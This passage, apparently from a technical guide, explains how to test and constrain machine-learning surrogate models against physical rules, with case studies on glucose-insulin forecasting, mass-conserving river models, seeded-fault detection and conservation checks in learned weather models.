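| Build the rule in | Restrict the model so that no choice of weights can break the rule | The rule holds for every input, if the code is right | Accuracy, if the rule is false or the data breaks it |
| Correct the output | Replace the output with a nearby value that the rule allows | The corrected output obeys the rule | Outputs that were right before the correction |

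The correct answers for new data must come from a solver or from measurements, unless the data is for an invariance rule. In that case, a developer can transform existing records and already knows the answers for the new ones, as in the retraining of the power-flow models.

A penalty needs only the rule, so the Bombardier team could use one for flights that nobody had flown. However, it can cover only quantities that the model outputs. *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction* (2026) describes a flood model that predicts the water's depth in each map cell but not its speed, so its penalty cannot track flow between cells. The penalty instead checks whether changes in depth roughly cancel within blocks of five by five cells, after allowing for rain. The paper warns that this does not enforce an exact mass balance.

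Building a rule in gives the strongest guarantee, but it can make a model much less accurate, as it did in the earthquake study.

Output correction is easy for a range rule, because the program can move any value outside the range to the nearest limit. For a balance rule, correction can make accurate predictions wrong. Suppose 10 litres per second enter a junction, and the true flows in the three pipes that leave it are 4, 3 and 3. A model predicts 4, 3 and 2, so 1 litre per second is missing. Scaling all three predictions up by 10/9 restores the balance but gives about 4.4, 3.3 and 2.2. The two correct predictions are now wrong, and the balance check no longer detects an error. Directional rules are harder to enforce by correction because they compare two outputs, and the program has only one when it makes the correction.

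### Why glucose models get insulin backwards

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over time. Too much can push glucose below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), the usual threshold for low glucose, and severe lows can cause seizures, coma or death. Some pumps read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust the dose automatically, based on a glucose forecast.

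A model that supplies this forecast should follow the directional rule that more insulin, all else equal, must not raise the predicted glucose. If the model breaks the rule, a pump could respond to low glucose by giving more insulin.

A model trained on recorded data can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. Patients take a large dose of insulin, called a *bolus*, before they eat. The meal raises their glucose within minutes, while the insulin takes an hour or two to bring it down. The records often omit the meal. Automatic pumps add to the problem by delivering more insulin when glucose is already rising.

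Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured the effect with simulated patients on an automatic pump. In the ordinary simulated records, the correlation between the pump's steady background insulin and later glucose was +0.45. When Namazi and Shakeri changed only the insulin, it was −0.93. Six forecasting models trained on the ordinary records predicted the right direction for a change in background insulin in only 4.7 to 9.5 per cent of cases. For single boluses, they were right in 48 to 86 per cent of cases. A seventh model could not respond to insulin because it forecasts each quantity separately.

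As with asthma and pneumonia, the learned pattern can be useful. A bolus often means that a meal is coming, so the pattern helps a model that only warns the patient about high glucose, but it is dangerous in a model that helps to choose the dose.

### The first formal check

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) were the first to check the insulin rule with a solver, in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*. They trained three small networks on records from a clinical trial. Each network takes the last half hour of glucose and insulin readings and predicts glucose an hour ahead. The researchers excluded data in which a meal fell between the inputs and the predicted reading, which should have weakened the misleading pattern.

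The solver compared two copies of a network whose inputs differed in one insulin reading by up to 0.1 units, about as much as a pump delivers in the background. In the two ordinary networks, this extra insulin could raise the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL.

The solver's first counterexamples used glucose histories seldom found in patients. Kushner and colleagues therefore repeated the check with 10,800 glucose histories from the trial, and the largest violations were nearly the same. In one of these histories, glucose had fallen to 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Adding 0.1 units of insulin 15 minutes earlier raised the forecast from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

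The violations were smaller when glucose was high. Kushner and colleagues suggest that this is because patients with high glucose often take a bolus without eating, so the records show insulin lowering glucose. Only 6 per cent of the readings were in the low range, where a mistake about insulin is most dangerous.

Their third network has the rule built in. It keeps insulin and glucose apart in its first layer, and training may not give any insulin input a positive weight there. All later weights must be zero or positive. A miniature version with one unit shows why this works:

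predicted glucose = 100 + 10 × max(0, 4 − 2 × insulin)

With no insulin the prediction is 140, with one unit it is 120, and with two or more it is 100. The prediction can never rise as insulin increases, and neither can a sum of such terms. The solver confirmed that the full network obeys the rule.

The constraint had almost no effect on accuracy. The two ordinary networks had root-mean-square errors of 46 and 47 mg/dL, and the constrained one had 46. But none of the three was very accurate, since predicting that glucose will not change gives an error of 56. The constraint might reduce the accuracy of a better model more.

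The constrained network also responded less to insulin than the other two. Whenever training pushes an insulin weight above zero, the program resets it to zero. A misleading pattern in the data can therefore produce a network that satisfies the rule but responds too little to insulin to be useful for choosing a dose.

### Keeping a network close to a trusted model

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, correct the network's output and keep the correction in place during training. They start with a reference model that obeys the rule. For glucose, this model is a linear formula with negative insulin weights.

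Their method divides the space of inputs into cells and samples the reference model in each one to find its lowest and highest output. The network then chooses only a position between these limits:

prediction = low + s × (high − low)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes. If the reference model's outputs in a cell run from 110 to 130 mg/dL and s is 0.25, the prediction is 115.

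The prediction therefore differs from the reference model by at most the size of the cell times the reference model's fastest rate of change. Sridhar and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss of accuracy. If the uncorrected network is always within ε of the truth, the corrected one is within 2ε plus an amount that shrinks as the cells get smaller. The proof assumes that the real system stays close to the reference model.

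The test of the insulin rule used data from a simulated patient and added 0.6 to 1.0 units of insulin to each test case. The table shows how far predictions moved in the wrong direction, presumably in mg/dL.

| Training method | Largest violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.84 | 1.32 |
| Penalty | 3.81 | 1.25 |
| Output limits, about 1,000 cells | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| Output limits, about 1,500 cells | 0.20 | 0.003 |
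| Output limits, about 2,000 cells | 0.18 | 0.003 |

The penalty method, an *augmented Lagrangian* that adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, barely helped. The output limits reduced the largest violation by 95 per cent with the finest division into cells. They did not remove the violations completely, because they guarantee only that the network stays close to a model that obeys the rule, and its predictions can still move the wrong way within a cell. The prediction error was about the same for every method.

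Penalties can work much better than this. *Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) penalises the slope of the model's response instead of its distance from a reference model. The slope for insulin must lie between two negative numbers, so the penalty also applies to a model that ignores insulin. On simulated patients, a score for responding in the right direction rose from 0.478 to 0.938, where 1 is perfect. The error in predictions two hours ahead also rose, from 18.3 to 24.9 mg/dL.

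That loss of accuracy may be avoidable. In the same experiments, a standard recurrent network trained to rank the effects of different treatments scored 0.899 for direction with an error of only 13.1 mg/dL, although it responded more weakly to both insulin and carbohydrate. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues note that their penalty acts only at the points sampled in training and does not guarantee how a complete forecast will respond.

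### Error and direction on the same patients

In October 2026, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, compared six forecasting models on both error and direction of response, using six to eight weeks of records from each of 25 people with automatic pumps. Their own model trains a neural network together with a short physiological equation:

rate of change of glucose = −k (G − G₀) − S × active insulin + c × active carbohydrate

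G is the current glucose and G₀ is the level it tends to return to. The method fits G₀, k, S and c to each person, and S and c cannot be negative, so the equation always responds in the right direction. Training minimises the network's prediction error plus its disagreement with the equation, but only the network makes the final forecast.

For the direction test, Zhang and colleagues took moments when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, added a bolus of 2 units, and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same. The errors in the table are median absolute errors, in mg/dL, for forecasts 30 minutes ahead. They come from two periods, one with records of background insulin and one without.

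| Model | Expected direction after a bolus | Error with background records | Error without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological equation alone | 100% | 18.89 | 16.60 |
| Network trained with the equation | 85% | 16.24 | 15.38 |
| The same network trained alone | 71% | 16.23 | 16.65 |
| Transformer | 41% | 16.03 | 18.65 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 11% | 15.81 | 17.32 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 1% | 17.52 | 18.90 |

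With background records, a developer choosing by error alone would pick the GRU, which responded to insulin in the wrong direction in 89 per cent of cases. Its lower error compared with the network trained with the equation was not statistically significant. All six models responded correctly to extra carbohydrate at low glucose in nearly every case, so passing one directional rule is weak evidence that a model will pass another.

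At 85 per cent, the network still gave the wrong response in about one case in seven. The right responses were also small, with 2 units of insulin lowering the median forecast an hour ahead by only 3.9 mg/dL. When Zhang and colleagues instead increased the insulin still active from earlier doses, the forecast moved in the expected direction in 57 per cent of cases. They trained each network only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

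They also measured whether the two parts of the training objective pulled the network's weights in the same direction. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same), the result was −0.90 with background records and −0.83 without. They interpret this as a conflict between the patterns in the data and the equation. This is plausible, but the number is weak evidence of how serious the conflict is, because training settles where the two pulls cancel, and there they must be opposite even if the disagreement is small.

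### River models that must conserve water

The rules in the insulin studies and in river forecasting are both true, but the insulin data was misleading, and the river measurements may not satisfy the river rule.

A river model can score well on accuracy without conserving water. For HydroTuring, Li and colleagues built a model with a 15 per cent leak. It scores 0.93 on a standard measure where 1 is a perfect match with the measured flow, compared with 0.97 for a version without the leak.

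Hoedt and colleagues built conservation into a neural network in *MC-LSTM* (2021). An ordinary LSTM keeps a memory of past inputs as a list of numbers with no physical meaning. In the mass-conserving version these numbers are amounts of water, and on each day:

water stored = water stored the day before + rain and snow − river flow − other losses

The network learns how to divide the water among its stores and when to release it, but it cannot create water. "Other losses" covers all unmeasured losses, mainly evaporation.

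This term means the constraint works in only one direction. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of rain a year, of which 500 mm reaches the river. If the gauges record only 900 mm, the network can still match the river's flow by reducing the other losses from 500 mm to 400 mm. If they record only 450 mm, it cannot match the flow, because it would have to release more water than it received. An unconstrained network can learn that the river carries more water than the gauges record.

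*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such errors explain why neural networks predict river flow better than traditional models. The hydrologist Keith Beven had proposed that traditional models do worse because they must conserve water even when the measurements don't balance. Frame and colleagues compared an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving version and a traditional model on about 530 catchments in the United States. They used two rainfall datasets with different long-term totals, so at least one must be wrong.

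Forcing the network to conserve water made it less accurate, but this loss was only a small part of the gap between the ordinary network and the traditional model. Beven's explanation therefore doesn't account for the whole gap. If it did, the constrained network would have performed about as poorly as the traditional model. The ordinary network had also learned to compensate for errors in the rainfall data that varied by place and time.

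There are at least three explanations for the loss of accuracy:

- **The measurements are wrong.** Rain gauges and flow gauges have errors, and a conserving model cannot always make up for them.
- **The catchment is not closed.** Groundwater can cross its boundary, so the balance leaves out real flows. Frame and colleagues raise the possibility that a catchment with fixed boundaries is the wrong unit to model.
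- **The model lacks a process.** If it cannot store snow properly, it may need extra water in spring to replace snow that it has already released.

A developer can relax the constraint by letting the model add or remove a limited amount of water. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) did this to allow for groundwater, and the fit improved, more in the timing and shape of the flow than in its total volume. The model tended to add water in snowy catchments in particular, and the paper concludes that this water probably made up for snow processes missing from the model. An engineer who looked only at the improved fit could have taken it as evidence of groundwater.

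Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, also found a problem with snow. They trained a strict and a relaxed model of a mountain catchment in Colorado only on measured river flow, then compared the water stored in the models with separate data on snow and soil moisture. The flow predictions were competitive with those of other models, and the stored water resembled the soil moisture data. But snow water left storage in winter, when it should have stayed until spring. A balance check on the strict model could not reveal this, because the amounts of water add up whether it leaves in winter or spring.

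Sometimes a constraint is unnecessary. In *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), an unconstrained LSTM predicted flow through a river network, and its predictions conserved water about as well as the measurements and a physical model did. Developers should therefore check how closely the training data and an unconstrained model follow a law before building that law into the model.

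### What a pass means after training

The repairs change what the original test measures:

| How developers used the rule | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| Built it in | The code matches the design |
| Corrected the output to fit it | The correction works |
| Penalised violations of it | Training worked on cases like these |
| Used it to choose between models | Slightly less than it seems, because the choice favours lucky results |
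| Kept it back | The model follows a rule that nobody trained it to follow |

A built-in rule is still worth testing, because the code may contain a mistake or a later step may undo the guarantee. For example, if a program adjusts the glucose forecast after the constrained network has computed it, the adjusted forecast may break the insulin rule. HydroTuring notes that hydrology had no shared test of whether trained models honour their built-in constraints. A single violation is enough to show a fault in the code, but the test can't show what the model learned from its data, however many times the model passes.

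If a model was penalised during training for breaking a rule, testing it on that rule gives little evidence of what else it has learned. The direction score of 0.938 in *Interventional Flow Matching* comes from new simulated patients, so it shows that the model also follows the rule for patients it had not trained on. But the score measures much the same behaviour as the penalty, so it is poor evidence that the model has learned other effects of insulin.

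Namazi and Shakeri's results show that a model's score on one kind of test can be a poor guide to its score on another. The model with the best direction score for boluses, 86 per cent, picked the best of 14 doses in only 6 per cent of episodes, which is no better than guessing. Another model scored 73 per cent for direction but picked the best dose in 31 per cent of episodes.

### Keeping rules back for the final test

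Developers routinely keep some data out of training, and they can do the same with rules. The split has to happen before training starts:

1. **Group rules that express the same fact.** "More insulin must not raise glucose" and "less insulin must not lower it" belong together. So does the rule that the largest of four doses must give the lowest forecast, because it follows from the first rule. If developers train on one of these, the others are no longer independent tests.
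2. **Enforce the rules that prevent serious harm.** Leaving the insulin rule out of training to get a cleaner test would produce a worse model. Keep back rules about other aspects of the same behaviour, such as its size or timing.
3. **Give the reserved rules to someone outside the development team.** That person also sets the valid domains and tolerances in advance.
4. **Keep back cases as well.** For rules used in training, test on new patients, aircraft or catchments, and start a new search for violations instead of reusing the old ones.
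5. **Run the reserved rules once, on the finished model.** If the model fails and the developers use the result to repair it, the rule becomes a training rule, and the next version needs a new one.

If a glucose model is trained to follow the rule that insulin lowers glucose, a rule held back for testing could be that a bolus given now should hardly change the forecast for five minutes ahead, because insulin takes time to act. A model that has only learned to subtract something from its forecast whenever it receives a bolus would pass a test of the first rule but fail a test of the second.

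In the Colorado study, the developers built the water balance into a river model and trained it on river flow, but not on snow measurements. Comparing the model with snow data was therefore a fair test, and it exposed an error that neither the water balance nor the flow data had shown. If the developers now add a penalty for releasing snow too early, they will need to test the next version against something else, such as summer evaporation.

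Few projects have enough independent rules to reserve many for testing. Developers with only three or four may need to use all of them in training. The test report should then state how the developers used each rule, so that readers do not mistake a list of passes for independent evidence.

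## What passing the rules shows about accuracy and safety

A model of the heated pipe that ignores its inputs and always predicts 40 °C is useless. It still passes many of the rules that a tester might write:

| Family | Rule for the pipe | Result for the constant model |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The outlet is no colder than the inlet and stays below 100 °C | Passes unless the inlet is above 40 °C |
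| Directional | More power never lowers the outlet temperature | Always passes |
| Directional, with a minimum response | At 0.5 kg/s, an extra 4 kW warms the water by at least 1 °C | Always fails |
| Invariance, output unchanged | Doubling both flow and power changes nothing | Always passes |
| Invariance, output changes in a known way | Water that enters 5 °C warmer leaves 5 °C warmer | Always fails |
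| Balance | The heat gained equals the heater power | Passes only where 40 °C happens to be right |
| Compound | If the heater is off, the outlet is as warm as the inlet | Fails unless the inlet is at 40 °C |
| Temporal | The outlet exceeds 35 °C within a minute of the heater starting | Always passes |

The rules that this model fails tie the size of the output to the inputs, but some balance rules do not. For example, a flow model that predicts zero velocity everywhere has exactly zero divergence, so it passes a balance rule that checks only divergence. It also passes the mirror and renumbering rules. It fails only when a rule compares its prediction with the flow entering the channel.

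A correct model must satisfy every true domain rule, so each rule is a *necessary condition* of correctness. Passing would prove a model correct only if the rules were also a *sufficient condition*, meaning that only correct models satisfy them. Adding rules reduces the number of wrong models that can pass, but rarely to zero. The heat balance for a pipe without losses is one of the few exceptions. Even a proof that a model obeys a rule throughout a region does not show that the model is correct there, since the constant model obeys several of these rules everywhere.

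### Ten seeded faults in a flow model

Testers can measure how much a set of rules misses by deliberately putting faults into a model and counting how many the rules catch. Li and colleagues did this with their model of flow past a cylinder. They put ten faults into the software around the trained network and ran three of the checks that came out of their screening: renumbering the mesh points, mirroring the flow, and comparing the divergence with that of the reference data.

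| Fault | Caught by |
|---|---|
| Inflow set to zero | Divergence |
| Velocity at the walls not zero | Divergence |
| Output not converted back to physical units | Divergence |
| The two velocity components swapped | Mirror |
| Mesh connections scrambled | Mirror |
| Some mesh connections dropped | – |
| Output doubled | – |
| Sign of the predicted change reversed | – |
| Time step doubled | – |
| Sideways velocity set to zero | – |

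The checks caught five of the ten faults. Li and colleagues describe these five as gross corruptions that any check sensitive to divergence or symmetry would catch. Renumbering the mesh points caught none, because none of the ten faults depends on how the points are numbered.

The network failed the mirror rule before anyone added a fault, so Li and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if it increased the violation by more than half. The two faults that the rule caught increased the violation by 69 to 142 per cent. Dropping connections changed it by 32 per cent and so went undetected. Without a fault-free copy for comparison, a tester would have seen the network fail the rule with or without a fault.

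A repeat of the experiment used six trained versions of the network, with five random renumberings each. The rules caught four faults in all 30 trials and five faults in none. The mirror rule caught the scrambled connections in all 20 trials on four versions of the same size, but in none of the 10 trials on the other two, one wider and one deeper. A detection rate measured on one network may therefore not apply to another.

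### Errors that leave the measured quantities unchanged

The doubled output went undetected at every strength that Li and colleagues tried. They multiplied the output by 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 4, and none of the checks caught it on any of the six versions. The arithmetic of the mirror rule shows why. If a is the original prediction and b is the second prediction mirrored back, the rule measures the relative difference |a − b| / |a|. Multiplying both predictions by s gives

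|sa − sb| / |sa| = |a − b| / |a|

so the result is the same for any positive s. Renumbering is unaffected for a similar reason. The divergence stayed below the limit of 1.5 times the reference, and even an exact zero-divergence rule would not have helped, because s times zero is zero. Comparing the output with a few recorded flows would expose a factor of four at once, which is one reason to keep measuring the held-out error.

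Setting the sideways velocity v to zero removes half of what the model predicts, and the rules did not detect this change either. The mirror rule requires v to reverse its sign on the other side of the channel, so that v(x, −y) = −v(x, y), and a velocity of zero everywhere satisfies this. The velocity also stays zero however the tester numbers the points.

Oddly, a partial version of this fault was easy to catch. When Li and colleagues set the sideways velocity to zero at 25 to 99 per cent of the points, the renumbering rule caught it on all six versions. This is partly an artefact of their code, which chose the affected points by number. A real fault is more likely to affect a physical region, such as the area next to a wall, which renumbering would not reveal.

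As these cases show, a set of rules cannot detect an error that leaves every quantity the rules measure unchanged. Running the same rules on more inputs does not help, so the tester needs a rule that measures something else. In the cylinder example, eddies break away behind the cylinder and push the flow from side to side at a frequency that depends on the flow's speed. A rule could check that frequency, and a model without sideways velocity would fail it.

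A weather forecast can pass the physical rules and still be badly wrong. Suppose it places a storm, along with its winds, pressures and temperatures, 500 km too far east over the ocean. The air still conserves its mass and the winds still match the pressures, but warnings based on the forecast would go to the wrong city. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026), which tests a regional model against four physical balances, accordingly notes that the four are not a complete check of physical consistency.

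### Other detection rates, and how realistic the faults are

Other experiments have found lower detection rates than five in ten. Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well metamorphic relations detect faults in twelve small scientific programs, including three surrogates and three machine-learning models. Language models wrote 292 faulty versions of the programs. On average, a given type of rule caught 10.4 per cent of a program's faults (8.9 per cent for the surrogates and 11.2 per cent for the machine-learning models). The type best suited to a program caught an average of 27.5 per cent, and the other types 6.1 per cent. One of the missed faults cut a surrogate's training from a maximum of 1,000 iterations to 5.

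In the same study, Li and colleagues report that suitable rules caught all 30 of the real defects they included. They had included a defect only after confirming that a rule could detect it, so this result doesn't measure how often rules catch defects. They also describe a real defect that the rules missed. A version of NumPy, a widely used numerical library, set the last binary digit of certain random numbers to zero. The numbers still had the right mean, range and distribution, so the faulty version passed every rule about those properties.

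*Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (Saha, 2019) similarly found that rules from earlier studies caught only 14.8 per cent of 709 seeded faults. These percentages cannot be compared directly, because each depends on how severe the chosen faults are.

Testers use invented faults because real ones are hard to reproduce. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite a survey in which only about 3 per cent of online reports of deep-learning faults were reproducible. They collected 86 reproducible real bugs and compared them with faults that software tools inserted into the corrected versions. Some tools change the data or the training code and train a new model. Others edit a trained model directly, which is far quicker.

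Ahmed and colleagues found that, for most kinds of fault added before training, an input that revealed the invented fault had a 50 to 60 per cent chance of also revealing the real bug. For edits to a trained model, the chance was at most about 50 per cent. Among all inputs that revealed at least one of the two faults, the share that revealed both was typically 15 to 25 per cent for faults added before training and below 20 per cent for edits to trained models.

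These figures come from counting wrong answers on test data, so they may differ for rule-based tests. They are still a reason not to read "five of ten" as "half of all real defects", which Li and colleagues also warn against. Seeded faults are more useful for comparing two sets of rules on the same faults and for finding which kinds of fault a set misses.

### Weather models that forecast well and break physical rules

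A model that fails rule-based tests can still be useful. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned model called AIFS alongside its physics-based one. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall. It also predicted more rain from convection, such as thunderstorms, than rain in total. Its rain forecasts were still about as good as those of the physics-based model.

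The revised version replaces negative rainfall with zero during training as well as in use, and predicts convective rain as a fraction of the total. Its rain forecasts gained about a day of skill, so a five-day forecast is now about as good as a four-day forecast was. When Moldovan and colleagues retrained the model without the limit on rainfall, most of the gain disappeared. The violations therefore reflected a real weakness in a model that was already useful. The revised version is 12 to 24 hours ahead of the physics-based model in forecasting large-scale pressure and temperature patterns, although it does not enforce conservation of mass or energy.

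*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on such laws, using a ten-day forecast started on each day of 2020. The reference is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model and that most learned models are trained on. HRES is ECMWF's physics-based forecast, NeuralGCM combines a physics solver with neural networks, and the other three models are purely learned.

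| Over or after ten days | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in the mass of dry air (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | – | −0.0001 |
| Drift in water, relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | – | +0.02 |
| Drift in energy, relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | – | +0.003 |
| Mismatch between wind and pressure, beyond that in ERA5 (m/s) | 0.17 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 28.79 | −0.50 |
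| Smallest weather patterns kept (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 | 315 |

Pangu-Weather lost about 2.7 per cent of the atmosphere's water over ten days, compared with the trend in ERA5, and GraphCast gained about 1.8 per cent. But the physics-based forecast also drifted, and its energy drifted more than GraphCast's. NeuralGCM's good results for mass are weaker evidence, because Kasteleyn and colleagues had no surface pressure from that model and used ERA5's values instead.

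Kasteleyn and colleagues also measured deviations from *hydrostatic balance*, the rule that the thickness of a layer of air between two pressure levels in the lower atmosphere should match its temperature and humidity, since warm air takes up more space. All five models deviated from it less than ERA5 did. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this in the learned models to blurring. A model trained to minimise its average error tends to predict a smooth average of the possible outcomes, which contains fewer of the sharp features that disturb the balance. Small deviations caused by blurring are a warning sign, because a blurred forecast is closer to that of the constant model in the bottom row of the table.

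*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) supports this explanation with a different balance, between wind and pressure. Three learned models appeared slightly or clearly more balanced than ERA5, but most of the difference disappeared after the study smoothed ERA5 to the same level of detail. The target for such a rule should therefore be the deviation found in the real atmosphere at the same resolution, and a tester should investigate deviations that are larger or smaller.

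Kasteleyn and colleagues also checked whether Pangu-Weather's forecasts were less accurate on days when they broke the physical rules more, and found little connection. No single conservation or balance measure explained more than 7.4 per cent of the day-to-day variation in forecast error. For this model, then, rule checks and accuracy tests provide largely separate information. The comparison covers only one model, so it does not show whether models that follow the rules better are also more accurate.

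There is some evidence that enforcing conservation can make a model more accurate. In *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) modified the weather model FuXi to conserve air, water and energy, and its forecasts improved, especially at longer range. Strict conservation, however, made the river models in the previous section less accurate.

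### A rule that held for ten days and then failed

A pass also applies only to the quantities, places and times that the tester checked. Earlier studies found that learned weather models kept hydrostatic balance at least as well as ERA5 for ten days in the layer between about 1.5 and 5.5 km above the ground. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked more layers for much longer in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*. They ran a learned model, FourCastNet 3, on its own output for up to two years, five times from each of four start dates in 2021.

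All 20 runs broke down numerically, 18 of them within the first year. In every run, the imbalance exceeded a fixed limit at least 58 days before the breakdown. It was largest over the tropics, roughly 16 to 20 km up, in a layer the earlier studies had not covered. When the imbalance first crossed the limit, the average temperature near the ground was typically still within 0.1 °C of the reference.

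Checking a physical rule thus gave warning well before the ordinary temperature figures looked wrong. But every uncorrected run broke down, so the experiment does not show how often runs that don't break down cross the same limit.

### River models under changed weather

Engineers often want a model to make predictions that can't be checked against measurements, such as how much water a river will carry in a warmer climate. *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether the predicted river flow responds as expected when the weather inputs are changed. It compares learned models with traditional ones, which represent a catchment as a few connected stores of water.

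The learned models predicted the measured flows more accurately, both in the period used for fitting and in a later one. But the size of their response to changed weather, and sometimes its direction, depended on their training data. As with the glucose models, a low held-out error did not guarantee a correct response.

Reichert and colleagues also found that models which passed the same test could still give different answers. Suppose one model predicts that two degrees of warming will reduce a river's flow by 3 per cent, and another predicts 20 per cent. Both pass a rule that the flow must fall. A town that depends on the river might need a new reservoir under one prediction but not the other, and it cannot use the rule to decide which to trust.

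The expected direction of a response is uncertain in some catchments. According to Li and colleagues, the river study sorted its results by elevation and set aside catchments where uncertainty in the weather data dominated the response. *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024), a separate study of how learned models respond to warming, argues for building physical constraints into models that make such projections.

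### What zero violations in 3,000 tests can show

Under the right conditions, a clean test result does support a numerical claim. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs independently from real operating conditions, and the model breaks no rule on any of them. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The tester can find the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

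(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a model breaks no rules on 3,000 randomly drawn inputs, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it breaks a rule on fewer than about 0.1 per cent of inputs. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would find no violations. For a large number of draws n with no violations, this upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million draws. One violation in 3,000 draws raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.16 per cent, and three raise it to 0.26 per cent.

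The limit covers all the rules together if the tester runs every rule on every draw. For a directional rule, the limit also depends on how the tester changes the input, because larger changes may produce more or fewer violations.

Like an average error, an overall rate can hide a rare condition in which the model always fails. If severe icing occurs on 0.05 per cent of flights, a random sample of 3,000 flights includes 1.5 with severe icing on average and has a 22 per cent chance of including none. A model that breaks a rule whenever icing is severe could easily pass. To make a claim about icing, the tester needs a separate sample of icing flights.

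The calculation also assumes that each test input is as likely to expose a violation as an ordinary input in service. A guided search breaks this assumption. It usually finds more violations than random sampling, but it can also settle in a region where violations are rare. Three thousand searched inputs without a violation therefore give no upper limit on the violation rate in service.

Repeated or similar inputs also give fewer independent results. Suppose the 3,000 inputs come from 30 recorded flights, each with 100 small variations. If the variations of a flight nearly always pass or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 per cent, almost a hundred times higher than for 3,000 independent inputs. Li and colleagues give a similar warning about their flow model's ten failures of the mirror rule, which occurred at consecutive moments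 of one flow.

Seeded faults have the same problem, since ten faults in one model are not ten independent trials. *torchtest2* (2026), a tool that checks neural networks for common mistakes, therefore calculates the uncertainty of a detection rate by resampling whole models, each with all its faults. Testers can resample whole flights, patients or catchments in the same way.

Repeating the whole test until the model passes also invalidates the claim, even with fresh inputs each time. If developers test 20 versions that each have a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, about one will pass by chance.

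### From a violation rate to a rate of harm

An insulin pump that forecasts glucose every five minutes makes 288 forecasts a day. A violation rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about two violations a week. Whether a violation hurts the patient depends on how wrong the forecast is, whether glucose is low at the time, and whether a separate dose limit stops the pump from acting on the forecast. Consecutive forecasts use nearly the same readings, so violations may come in runs and lead to several wrong doses in a row.

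To estimate harm, an engineer has to add up, over all situations:

chance of the situation × chance that a wrong output leads to a wrong action × damage done

The violation rate contains none of the last two factors. It also leaves out every wrong output that breaks no rule.

In AIFS, the errors that break rules are not always the harmful ones. A forecast of slightly negative rain breaks an obvious rule, but a forecaster can safely read it as "no rain". The revised version never predicts negative rain, but it predicts rainfall above 10 mm a day too rarely, and Moldovan and colleagues found it less skilful than the physics-based model for such rain. Predicting too little heavy rain breaks none of the model's rules, even though heavy rain causes floods.

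A sound model may still violate a rule. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 study of rule-based fault detection, describe a neural network whose training encouraged its output to be zero at a boundary but did not force it to be. The output missed zero by 0.0005, five times a strict tolerance, but the network had no other faults. The same error could matter in another application, where a later calculation multiplies it.

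A test report that gives only the number of violations does not show how serious they are. For each group of violations, the tester should also record the largest deviation in physical units, the conditions in which it occurred and the decision the output would have influenced. A model that breaks the insulin rule in 1 per cent of cases, always by 1 mg/dL and at high glucose, is probably safer than one that breaks it in 0.1 per cent of cases by 30 mg/dL when glucose is already low.

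### Errors that the rules share with the simulator

A surrogate can pass every strict rule and still be wrong if the rules share a false assumption with the simulator that produced its training data. Suppose the simulator of the heated pipe and the tester's heat balance both assume that no heat escapes. With an inlet at 20 °C and the flow and power of the worked example, both give an outlet temperature of 40 °C. A surrogate that reproduces the simulator exactly has no held-out error and passes the balance. If the real pipe loses a tenth of the heat supplied, the water leaves at 38 °C, and the surrogate's prediction is 2 °C too high.

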